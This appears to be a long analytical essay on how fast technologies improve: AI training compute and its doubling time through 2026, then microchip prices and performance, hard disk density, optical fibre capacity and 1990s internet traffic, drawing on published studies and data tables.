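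The same summary lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, relays a later New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, so the estimate implies a doubling time between 5.7 and 6.5 months, depending on when in 2026 GPT-6 Astra was finished. The fivefold trend would have reached at least 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Parekh also calculates a 50-million-fold rise from GPT-1, released in 2018, to GPT-6 Astra, or a doubling about every four months. But GPT-1 was tiny even for its time, and language models grew especially fast until they caught up with the largest game-playing systems around 2020.

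A rough count of chips is consistent with the slower figure. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the largest training system due for completion in 2026, in Texas, will have about 160 times the raw speed of the largest in 2022, which OpenAI used for GPT-4. That is growth of 3.55-fold a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months.

Other leading models may have used much less training compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The remaining models could have used much more. *Over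 eight months of progress in two* cites speculation that Claude Mythos, the most powerful Claude model of early 2026, used about 10²⁷ FLOP.

Developers may have chosen to keep their largest training runs smaller than they could have been. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies that use much of their compute to test training methods before they commit to a long run. Grok 4 was trained with more compute than any other known model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller competing models.

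### Extending the 3.4-month trend to 2025

Grok 4 makes it possible to check the 2018 trend over a long period. AlphaGo Zero used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, and Grok 4 appeared 93 months later. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the calculation runs as follows:

93 / 3.4 = 27.4 doublings, or a 170-million-fold rise

3 × 10²³ × 1.7 × 10⁸ = 5 × 10³¹ FLOP

This is about 100,000 times what Grok 4 used. Actual compute rose about 1,700-fold, which is 10.7 doublings, or one every 8.7 months.

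Starting from AlphaGo Zero exaggerates the error, because its compute was far above OpenAI's fitted line. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report also called *AI and Compute*, calculated that the line had reached about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP when GPT-3 appeared. Extending it to July 2025 gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 1,000 times Grok 4's compute. The 8.7-month figure is misleading for the same reason. GPT-3 used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero but came 31 months later, and from GPT-3 to Grok 4 the doubling time was 5.8 months.

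A 1,000-fold overshoot is still very large for a trend that had fitted five years of data well. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold if it doubles every 5.8 months.

### Spending, faster chips and longer runs

A training run can use more compute by running on more chips, on faster chips or for longer. Epoch AI estimated all three factors for the largest models since 2018.

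| Source of growth | Yearly increase | Share of the three combined |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

Multiplied together, these growth rates give 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth in total compute. Few developers disclose all three numbers, so each estimate covers a different set of models. Chips may also have run closer to their peak speed over time, but too few models had utilisation figures to establish how much that added.

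The growth in compute can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If compute rises fivefold a year, each dollar must buy about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, and spending accounts for almost 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that costs had risen more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, spending's share would be about 60%.

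Hardware improved much more slowly than training compute grew. AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years (about 20 months) since 2023. If developers stopped increasing their spending, training compute would therefore double about as slowly as it did before 2010, when it doubled every 21 months.

Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth before larger budgets do. A developer that trains for too long ends up with a worse model than one that starts later with newer chips and better methods. Epoch AI put the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expected the largest language models to reach that limit around 2027. Their training time had been growing 1.4-fold a year. Without that increase, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would lengthen to 6.5 months unless developers added chips faster.

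### Forecasts that cost would end the trend

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked when the 3.4-month doubling trend would become unaffordable. At Google's 2021 computing prices, continuing the trend would have required a $450 million training run by the end of that year. By June 2026, a single run would have cost more than U.S. GDP. Even if the compute a dollar buys had doubled every two years, that date would have moved only to May 2027.

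Chips would have run out first, since Lohn and Musser estimated that by the end of 2025 one model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They thought the difficulty of coordinating so many chips was perhaps the main obstacle to larger models. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not already, and future progress to depend less on scale.

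The prediction that the 3.4-month doubling trend could not last was correct. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, cost about $490 million, roughly what the trend had required for 2021. Computing also became cheaper than the prediction had assumed. At the 2021 price it used, Grok 4's compute would have cost about $2.6 billion.

Cost does not explain when the trend broke. Epoch AI dates the slowdown to around 2018, four years before Lohn and Musser's forecast, and GPT-3 cost far less than AlphaGo Zero. Companies could have paid for larger runs but didn't. Once they started spending more, growth continued for years, more slowly than the 2018 estimate but still fast. GPT-4 appeared 14 months after Lohn and Musser's report, with roughly 65 times the compute of GPT-3. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing,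 but growth since then does not support this.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases a newer forecast on construction times instead of affordability. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, because developers must first buy chips, then build data centres, and eventually wait for new chip factories. OpenAI's total computing capacity was growing only about 2.2-fold a year in 2025. Its training runs could grow faster only by using a larger share of that capacity, which Epoch AI expected to be possible for another one to two years. Worldwide sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, also more slowly than training runs. The GPT-6 Astra figure would fit the start of such a slowdown, but it is a single second-hand estimate.

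### How far the lists can be trusted

Published models are a selective sample. Sevilla and colleagues favoured systems that were highly cited, historically important or better than their predecessors, and could include only those whose developers gave enough information. This worked reasonably well while companies published their methods. By 2026 the leading developers kept training compute secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged when he disclosed Anthropic's. When too little information is published about a model, Epoch AI has checked whether its benchmark scores are as high as those of models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Better training methods can produce the same scores with less compute, so this approach can wrongly count a model as above that threshold. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most recent years, when a new change in the doubling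 time would first appear.

The lists are also a poor guide to which models matter. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, took about 40,000 times less compute to train than AlphaGo Zero, which appeared the same year. Amodei and Hernandez included it in a separate list of important results that used only modest compute. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, which a count of operations does not measure.

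These limits affect the exact doubling time more than the outcome. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 20 to 24 months. At its fastest, excluding the effect of the AlphaGo models, it doubled about every four months, and since 2018 it has doubled every five to six. The doubling time has stayed far below its old value for more than a decade without continuing to shrink, so the outcome is "settled". Most of the growth in compute over this period comes from larger budgets.

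## Microchips in price indexes and benchmark tests

Computer chips have a much longer record than AI training runs. During the 1990s, their prices fell faster and their speed rose faster than before, and then both trends slowed. Economists still disagree about how much of this came from technology and how much from how chip makers, especially Intel, set prices.

### Moore's slower second forecast

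In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, a forecast that became known as Moore's law. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, based on experience up to that point (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017, *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling*). Over a decade, this change reduces the predicted growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

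People also quote a doubling time of 18 months. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) traces this figure to memory chips, whose capacity for many years quadrupled with each new generation, about every three years. Intel's processors stayed close to Moore's second forecast. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing), and the Pentium 4 of November 2000 had 42 million. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one about every two years. When economists looked at prices, they found a faster stretch within that period.

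### Prices at constant quality

Economists have two main ways to calculate a quality-adjusted price for chips. A matched-model index averages the price changes of individual chips that are on sale in two successive periods. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how a chip's price depends on features such as speed and memory, then works out how much the price of a chip with fixed features has changed.

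Suppose chip A costs $300 this year and next year. Next year, chip B, which is twice as fast, also goes on sale for $300. A matched-model index shows no change, because A's price stayed the same. A hedonic index based on speed shows a large fall, because $300 now buys twice as much speed. The two methods give similar results only if the manufacturer cuts A's price when B arrives.

### The break of 1994 and 1995

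Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, reported that the fall in processor prices "leapt to more than 90 percent per year" in 1994 and 1995. The average over his whole record, which began in 1985, was 54.1% a year. These appear to be logarithmic rates, since his other percentages match the data only if they are logarithmic. A logarithmic rate of 90% is an ordinary yearly fall of 59%, which halves the price about every nine months. Computer prices also began to fall faster, but the change was smaller because chips make up less than half of a computer's cost. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, computer prices fell 15.8% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 32.1% a year from 1995 to 1999.

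*Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) has the clearest figures for chips before and after the break. The table gives the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices, with the halving time in brackets.

| Type of chip | Before 1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 22.5% (33 months) | 47.1% (13 months) | 28.2% (25 months) |
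| Processors | 30.0% (23 months) | 63.1% (8 months) | 40.5% (16 months) |
| Memory chips | 28.4% (25 months) | 48.3% (13 months) | 11.1% (71 months) |

The figures before 1994 start in 1975, except those for processors, which start in 1988. To check whether the changes were due to chance, Aizcorbe and colleagues used a statistical test that searches every possible date for a change in the average rate. They found strong evidence of breaks in processor prices in 1994 and 2001. The evidence for memory chips was good for 1995 and weaker for 2001. For all chips together, there was only modest evidence of a single break, in 1995.

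The memory result also depends on the baseline. In Flamm's longer price record, memory prices halved every 14 to 15 months from 1974 to 1985. They fell much more slowly over the next ten years, during a string of international trade disputes, and then halved every 13 months from 1995 to 1999. On that record, the acceleration was mostly a return to the earlier rate. The series that Aizcorbe and colleagues used shows a slower fall in the early years, so the late 1990s look more unusual.

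### A shorter cycle between chip generations

Jorgenson explained the break by a shorter interval between new generations of manufacturing technology, which fell from about three years to about two. He attributed the faster pace to stronger competition. Each generation makes the smallest feature on a chip 30% narrower, so a transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If processing a given area of silicon always costs the same, the cost of a transistor halves with each generation. A three-year cycle then lowers that cost by 21% a year and a two-year cycle by 29%.

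Flamm traces the shorter cycle to the early 1990s, when SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a shared plan setting out what the industry would need from equipment and materials suppliers, and when. Intel also had to catch up, because its manufacturing had fallen as much as three years behind that of the memory makers after it left the memory business in 1985. It did so in 1997 by adopting a new generation of manufacturing technology every two years while others still took three, so part of its acceleration was a one-off gain.

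Jorgenson warned that the faster price decline could be temporary, since it depended on a two-year cycle that no existing economic model explained. The shift from a three-year cycle to a two-year one also explains only part of the faster decline. It would cut the halving time by a third, but the halving time for processor prices fell by almost two thirds.

### Profit margins and costs

To find the other causes, Aizcorbe and colleagues split the price of a transistor into two parts:

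price per transistor = (price / cost) × (cost per transistor)

The first part, the markup, is how much a company charges relative to its costs. The paper calculated it from the accounts of Intel for processors and Micron, an American manufacturer, for memory. A profit margin of 40% of sales, for example, means a markup of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.67. The paper counted employee stock options as a cost, which the companies' accounts did not, and left out Micron's personal computer business. The second part is each company's costs divided by the number of transistors it sold. Any remaining change in the quality-adjusted price had to come from improvements other than the number of transistors, or from errors in the data.

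The next table shows how much each part contributed to the two changes of pace, in percentage points a year. A minus sign means the part made prices fall faster.

| Contribution | Processors, from 1994 | Processors, from 2001 | Memory, from 1995 | Memory, from 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | −8.1 | +16.5 | −29.2 | +25.6 |
| Cost per transistor | −2.6 | +9.2 | −20.5 | +20.2 |
| Interaction of the two | +2.7 | −4.7 | +10.2 | −9.3 |
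| Everything else | −25.2 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +6.0 |
| Total change | −33.1 | +22.6 | −38.7 | +42.5 |

For memory chips, changes in markups mattered more than changes in costs, both when price declines sped up and when they slowed. Manufacturers had built too many factories by the mid-1990s, and prices fell steeply until mid-1998. For processors, markups and costs together explain only about a quarter of the acceleration in price declines. Aizcorbe and colleagues think most of the rest came from better designs, such as fast memory on the processor itself, and from buyers who would pay more for speed as the internet and graphics-heavy programs spread. They had no direct measure of either, so their explanation for the largest part of the acceleration is the least certain.

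Markups seem to explain most of the slowdown in the decline of processor prices after 2001. That result depends heavily on the dividing line, because moving it from 2001 to 2000 cuts the contribution of markups from 16.5 points to 5 and makes costs the main factor. Costs per transistor can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology, such as when a company sells a different mix of chips or spreads its research spending over fewer of them.

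Aizcorbe and colleagues therefore looked at the technology directly. The smallest feature that manufacturers could print on a chip went from 10,000 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in 1969 to 600 in 1993 and 65 in 2005. It shrank by 30% every 3.0 years until 1993 and every 1.9 years afterwards, with no slowdown around 2001. Intel also supplied production costs for its most advanced high-volume processors, excluding research spending and changes in the product mix. Cost per transistor fell by a fairly steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. Aizcorbe and colleagues concluded that technological progress had sped up in the 1990s, though by less than prices suggested, and had not slowed after 2001.

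This is good evidence about the size and cost of transistors. But computer buyers want programs to run faster, and programs' speed was already improving more slowly.

### Processor speed

Engineers measure a processor's performance by timing it on a standard set of programs, called a benchmark. The most widely used benchmarks come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit. The table combines three sets of estimates: the long series in Hennessy and Patterson's standard textbook, Pillai's figures for Intel in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (2013), and Flamm's estimates for Intel's desktop processors on SPEC's tests of everyday computing.

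| Series | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Late 1970s to mid-1980s | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Textbook | Mid-1980s to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| Intel | 1971–1989 | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Intel | 1990–2000 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Intel | 2001–2008 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Intel desktop | 1995–2000 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Intel desktop | 2000–2004 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| Intel desktop | 2005–2016 | 17% | 4.4 years |

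On SPEC's mathematical tests, growth after 2005 was faster, at about 25% a year. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) cites a much lower estimate of about 5% a year from Bill Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who had earlier predicted 19%. All of these rates are far below those of the 1990s.

Pillai uses a simple model to explain both changes of pace. Performance depends on the width of a transistor, ℓ, and the number of transistors, T:

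performance ∝ T^α / ℓ

Smaller transistors switch faster, and α measures how well a design turns extra transistors into extra speed. A company could add transistors without shrinking them, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. The most profitable choice in the model is to keep the chip the same size and let T grow in proportion to 1/ℓ², which gives:

performance ∝ 1 / ℓ^(1 + 2α)

If α is one half, close to an old rule of thumb among Intel's engineers, making transistors 30% narrower doubles performance. Shortening the cycle from three years to two then makes performance double every two years instead of every three. Pillai therefore attributes the acceleration to makers of chip-making equipment, which brought out improvements faster after 1990, and the slowdown to a lower α.

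Putting Pillai's growth rates for Intel into the formula, with a cycle of three years before 1990 and two years after, gives an α of about 0.55 for the first period, 0.64 for the second and 0.08 for the third. The final drop is so large partly because the model assumes that smaller transistors always run faster, so when they stopped getting faster, the loss appeared as a lower α.

Hennessy and Patterson date the acceleration to the mid-1980s and attribute it to better processor design. The shorter cycle between chip generations began only in the 1990s, so it can't have started the faster growth in their series. But it could have sustained that growth and contributed to the very high rates of 1995 to 2000.

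### The heat limit

For decades processors had become faster largely because their clock speed, the number of basic steps they take each second, kept rising. It stopped rising around 2004 because of heat. Hennessy (2020) gives the formula for the power a transistor uses:

power = frequency × C × V²

C is its capacitance, which determines how much electric charge it takes to switch it, and V is the voltage. When a transistor shrank by 30%, engineers could lower both C and V by about 30% and raise the frequency by about 43%:

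power per transistor = 1.43 × 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.49

The transistor also took up 0.49 times the area, so each square millimetre of chip produced as much heat as before. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended when voltages could no longer fall in proportion to size. With V held constant, the same calculation gives 1.43 × 0.7 = 1.0. Each transistor then uses as much power as the old one in half the space, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

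Raising clock speeds further would have required cooling too expensive for ordinary computers. In May 2004 Intel cancelled its latest single-core processor and turned to chips with several cores, each a separate processor. The fastest chips Intel sold stayed at about 4 billion steps a second (4 GHz) until the late 2010s. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 with advanced cooling, but its next processors were slower. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the same main cause, that higher speeds needed more power than was economically worthwhile.

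Extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it 4.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Heat also limits the number of cores, since a chip may overheat if they all run at full speed. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 up to half of a chip might have to be switched off at any moment.

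### Intel's list prices and the official index

The official US index of processor prices, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates with the matched-model method, shows an even sharper slowdown than the benchmarks. Byrne and colleagues noticed that Intel had changed its pricing while the index was slowing. Intel cut list prices within a year of launch for every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. If chips' list prices don't change, a matched-model index stays flat however good the new chips are, as with chip A above.

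Byrne and colleagues instead built a hedonic index that used SPEC scores to measure quality and included only prices from each chip's first year on sale. They also built one from technical features such as clock speed and number of cores. The table gives the average yearly fall in each index.

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores | 42% | 46% | 42% |
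| Hedonic, technical features | 41% | 18% | 14% |

According to the SPEC-based index, price declines never slowed. Flamm rejects this result, arguing that the index is biased because it leaves out features such as power consumption and memory, which affect both a chip's production cost and its speed. He cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, who added such features to the SPEC scores and found much slower price declines in recent years. Intel also sells most of its processors after their first year, and the prices Flamm collected from online shops fell more slowly after 2004 too.

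Byrne and colleagues had already answered the argument that retail prices don't reflect discounts to large computer makers. They also found that the index based on technical features mostly followed clock speed. By that index, processors did not improve at all between 2010 and 2013, while SPEC scores kept rising.

Their data allow a rough check without a regression. The list price of newly introduced processors fell by an average of 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance with all cores in use rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Dividing 0.89 by 1.29 gives 0.69, so the price per unit of performance fell about 31% a year and halved every 22 months. The SPEC-based index falls faster because the regression gave extra weight to speed. In most years after 2006, a processor that was 10% faster sold for about 28% more.

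Even 31% may be too high, since it covers only chips with published SPEC scores, which tended to be expensive. Their average launch price dropped from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, compared with a drop from $198 to $170 for chips without scores. The official 6% is almost certainly too low and the 42% probably too high, but Intel does not publish what its customers actually pay, so nobody outside the company can determine the true figure.

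### Slower and costlier generations

Intel kept to the two-year cycle until 2014. The company did not expect to ship its next generation until late 2019, more than five years later. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing new generations, which left only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making the most advanced processors.

From about 2012, several companies that design chips but pay others to make them, including Nvidia, complained that transistors were no longer getting much cheaper. A set of photomasks, the stencils for printing a chip's circuits, cost at most $700,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million for the 2014 generation. Intel could spread this cost over hundreds of millions of processors a year, but smaller companies often did better with older technology. In 2012 Intel showed investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% a year in the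 mid-2000s, but in 2015 it showed them declines of 12% to 18% a year for much the same period.

Memory prices, which depend less on Intel's decisions, also stopped falling. South Korea's export price for the main type of memory chip fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year from 2011 to 2016.

Chips were still improving in 2025 and 2026, but more slowly than in the 1990s. TSMC began volume production of what it calls its 3-nanometre generation at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025, so the interval between generations was back to three years. AI chips have improved faster, with performance per dollar doubling about every 20 months.

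### Different outcomes for different measures

| Measure | Before | At its fastest | Afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between chip generations | 3 years | 2 years | 2 years until 2014, then 3 to 5 | Settled for two decades, then returned or fell behind |
| Doubling time of performance, everyday tests | About 3 years | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | Fell behind |
| Doubling time of performance, mathematical tests | About 3 years | 1.4 years | 3.1 years | Returned |
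| Halving time of processor prices, official index | 23 months | 8 months | 11 years | Fell behind |
| Halving time of processor prices, SPEC-based index | 23 months | 8 months | 15 months | Settled |
| Halving time of memory prices | 25 months | 13 months | No fall from 2011 to 2016 | Fell behind |

The rough check on processor prices gives a halving time of 22 months, which would make the outcome "returned". Clock speed is not in the table because it stopped growing.

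## Hard disks, optical fibre and internet traffic in industry records

Hard disks also improved unusually fast in the 1990s, but their improvement then slowed even more than that of processors. Growth in optical fibre capacity and internet traffic sped up in the same decade. In each case, engineers or companies expected fast growth to continue, and some spent heavily as a result.

### Disk density since 1956

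Engineers compare disks by areal density, the number of bits on a square inch of platter. IBM's first disk drive held 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956, and a Toshiba drive held a trillion in 2015. The Computer History Museum's timeline entry for 2014 puts the average growth at 41% a year, or a doubling about every two years, though the actual rate was seldom close to that average.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
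|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 1971–1991 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1991 to late 1990s | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Late 1990s to about 2002 | About 100% | 1 year |
| 2003–2011 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2011–2016 | 8% | 9 years |

The first three rates come from the museum, and the other figures come from two IBM publications. *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) gives the rate of about 100%, and *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) gives the 39%. The last row is calculated from the yearly densities in the 2017 paper, which rose from 750 gigabits per square inch in 2011 to 1,100 in 2016. The same list shows that the slowdown began before 2011, since growth from 2008 to 2011 averaged only 25% a year.

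### More sensitive reading heads

A disk drive reads data with a head that flies just above the platter. Until 1991 the head used a coil, in which each passing bit produced a small voltage. Smaller bits have weaker magnetic fields, so the signal faded as density rose.

Magnetoresistive heads, which IBM introduced in 1991, contain a strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. They can detect much weaker fields than a coil can, which allowed engineers to shrink the bits. Giant magnetoresistive heads, which followed in the late 1990s, use a stack of magnetic layers a few nanometres thick, whose resistance depends on whether the layers are magnetised in the same direction. The change in resistance is several times larger than in the earlier heads, so engineers could shrink the bits again.

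In Grochowski and Halem's chart, growth rises to 60% a year with the first kind of head and to 100% with the second. Other changes helped, including lower-flying heads, better signal processing and new disk coatings. Grochowski and Halem wrote that growth "must surely slow" from 100% a year, but noted that every predicted limit on magnetic recording had so far proved wrong.

### The thermal limit on grain size

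The limit that did stop the fast growth comes from heat. A disk's coating consists of tiny magnetic grains, and each bit covers a number of them. Shrinking the bits without losing the signal in noise requires smaller grains, but the random motion of atoms at ordinary temperatures can reverse a grain's magnetisation. The average time before that happens is roughly:

time to reversal = 1 nanosecond × e^(KV / kT)

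K measures how strongly the material resists a change in magnetisation, V is the volume of the grain, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. When KV is 60 times kT, a grain keeps its direction for more than three billion years. Halving its volume cuts that to about three hours.

Engineers can compensate with a material that has a higher K. The head must then produce a stronger field to write the data, but such a small magnet can produce only a limited field.

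The industry gained several more years with perpendicular recording, which magnetises grains up or down instead of along the surface and allows stronger writing fields. In Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* (2005), Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, predicted that the technique would reach 400 to 500 gigabits per square inch within four years, and density reached 530 in 2009. He also expected it to reach a terabit in about six years, but Seagate reached that density in 2014, roughly three years late.

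By 2017 a bit on a hard disk measured about 58 by 11 nanometres. Manufacturers had started adding platters instead, going from four per drive to seven or eight as capacity rose from 4 to 10 terabytes. This is why the price of a gigabyte fell by 18% a year from 2013 to 2016 even though density grew by only 7% a year. At a constant cost per square inch, density growth alone would have lowered the price by 6.5% a year. Fontana and colleagues expected little more from this approach, because nobody can keep doubling the number of platters in a drive.

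### Kryder's forecast for 2020

The article's title named disk growth "Kryder's law", by analogy with Moore's. Four years later, Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that density would keep growing by about 40% a year. On that assumption, a two-platter, 2.5-inch laptop drive would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gave the capacity as 14 terabytes. The report called a 500-gigabyte drive typical for 2009. At 40% a year, that capacity would reach about 20 terabytes by 2020, which matches neither figure.

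All three figures were much too high. Growth of 40% a year from 530 gigabits per square inch in 2009 would have given about 21,000 in 2020. The actual density was 1,100 in 2016. The engineer David Rosenthal wrote on DSHR's Blog in November 2020 that smaller bits had contributed nothing for about four years, so the forecast density was about 20 times too high. Two-platter laptop drives held about 2 terabytes in 2020, also a twentieth of the forecast.

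The price forecast missed by a similar factor. A gigabyte of disk cost 3.9 cents in 2016. At a continued decline of 18% a year, 40 terabytes would have cost about $700 in 2020. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* dismissed the forecast in 2014. Laptop drives then stored about 500 gigabytes per platter and needed to reach 20 terabytes per platter within six years to meet it.

Kryder and Kim's forecast of 40% annual growth looked cautious because it was close to the average since 1956 and to the rate since 2003, not to the rate in the fastest years. It failed because the thermal limit was much closer than one would expect from the long record.

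The main conclusion of *What Comes After Hard Drives?* held up better. The paper compared disks with 13 newer kinds of memory and found that disks would probably still be the cheapest per terabyte in 2020. In 2016, flash memory, the main rival, cost eight times as much per gigabyte as disk. The paper also reported that flash would reach its technical limits before 2020, but manufacturers got around those limits by stacking memory cells in about 40 layers, and flash density kept growing by 33% a year.

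### Heat-assisted recording

Heat-assisted magnetic recording addresses the thermal limit by using a laser to warm a tiny spot on the platter, which lowers the material's resistance to a change in magnetisation. The head then writes the bit, which becomes stable as the spot cools. This lets manufacturers use materials with a high K, which allow smaller grains.

Kryder's team was already working on the method in 2005, but it repeatedly missed its expected dates. Rosenthal noted on DSHR's Blog (2016) that the industry seemed ready to delay it again, and by 2020 it still had not reached the mass market. In the talk *Future of Archival Storage* (2023), IBM described disk scaling as stagnant. IBM sells tape storage, which competes with disks, but the density figures support its description.

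Seagate announced a 30-terabyte heat-assisted drive in January 2024 and a 36-terabyte one a year later, each with ten platters. The 36-terabyte drive holds 3.6 terabytes per platter, compared with about 1.4 in the 10-terabyte drives of 2016. Capacity per platter grew by about 11% a year over that period, doubling every 6.6 years. Heat-assisted recording ended the standstill, but growth remained below the 25% a year of the 1970s and 1980s.

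The doubling time of disk density fell from 3.1 years to one year, then rose to between six and nine. Density is still far above its old trend. Growth of 25% a year from about 100 megabits per square inch in 1990 would have produced only 33 gigabits by 2016, a thirty-third of the actual figure.

### Many colours in one fibre

An optical fibre carries data as light in a thin strand of glass. Early systems sent a single colour down each fibre, so engineers could raise capacity only by sending signals faster. In the 1990s they began to use wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), in which several lasers send slightly different colours through the same fibre and a filter separates them at the far end. Optical amplifiers made this practical over long distances because they strengthen all the colours at once. The capacity of a fibre is then:

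capacity = number of colours × data rate of each colour

Communications of the ACM describes typical systems of the mid-2010s as having 80 colours of light, each carrying 100 gigabits a second, for a total of 8 terabits a second. Going from one colour to 80 is 6.3 doublings. Spread over ten years, that adds 55% a year to growth, on top of any increase in the speed of each colour. The extra growth stops once the colours fill the range that the amplifiers can handle.

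Bell Labs published several estimates of the growth in fibre capacity. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (Essiambre and Tkach, 2012) reports that the capacity of a fibre rose 10,000-fold in three decades but only tenfold in the last of them. That implies 1,000-fold growth over the first two decades, with capacity doubling every two years, then every three years in the last decade. *The coming capacity crunch* (2009) gives a faster rate of 100-fold per decade over the previous 20 years, or a doubling every 18 months, and attributes it mainly to WDM. It refers to both laboratory demonstrations, which had reached 32 terabits a second, and commercial systems, which had reached only several terabits a second.

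Growth before WDM is harder to isolate. If capacity grew 100-fold in the decade to about 2002, the figures from Essiambre and Tkach imply tenfold growth in the decade before, the same as in the decade after. In that case, the doubling time returned to its old value of three years. Product speeds suggest faster early growth. Commercial systems ran at about 45 megabits a second in 1980 and at 2.5 gigabits a second on a single colour by about 1991, which is a doubling every 1.9 years. By that measure, capacity grew more slowly after about 2002 than it had either before or during the WDM years.

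Equipment makers' summaries can hide the slowdown. Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* describes a rise of more than 100-fold in two decades as average growth of 40% a year. Growth of 40% a year would have produced an 840-fold rise over that time, and a 100-fold rise needs only 26% a year.

Part of the slowdown comes from physics. The number of bits that one signal pulse can carry depends on the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, a result Claude Shannon proved in 1948. Each extra bit therefore requires about twice as much power. In a fibre, more power also changes the optical properties of the glass, which distorts the signal, and beyond a certain point the distortion cancels the benefit. Nokia says its latest equipment is close to this limit. *From Scaling Disparities to Integrated Parallelism* (2017), another Bell Labs paper, warned that transmission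 could fall behind what networks need by a factor of four every five years. It proposed sending data along many parallel paths as well as in many colours. Winzer, Neilson and Chraplyvy (2018), in *Fiber-optic transmission and networking*, also expected very significant scaling problems.

The other part comes from demand. In *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (2010), Tkach wrote that interest and investment in long-distance transmission had declined since the optical equipment market collapsed around 2000. Carriers had far more capacity than they could sell, largely because they had expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did.

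### Measurements of internet traffic

The best estimates of internet traffic in the 1990s come from Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T. In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), they estimated how much data crossed the main long-distance links in the United States, known as backbones, each December.

| Period | Terabytes a month at the start | Terabytes a month at the end | Growth a year | Doubling time |
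|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 1.0 | 16.3 | 101% | 12 months |
| 1994–1996 | 16.3 | 1,500 | 860% | 3.7 months |
| 1996–2000 | 1,500 | 20,000–35,000 | 91–120% | 11–13 months |

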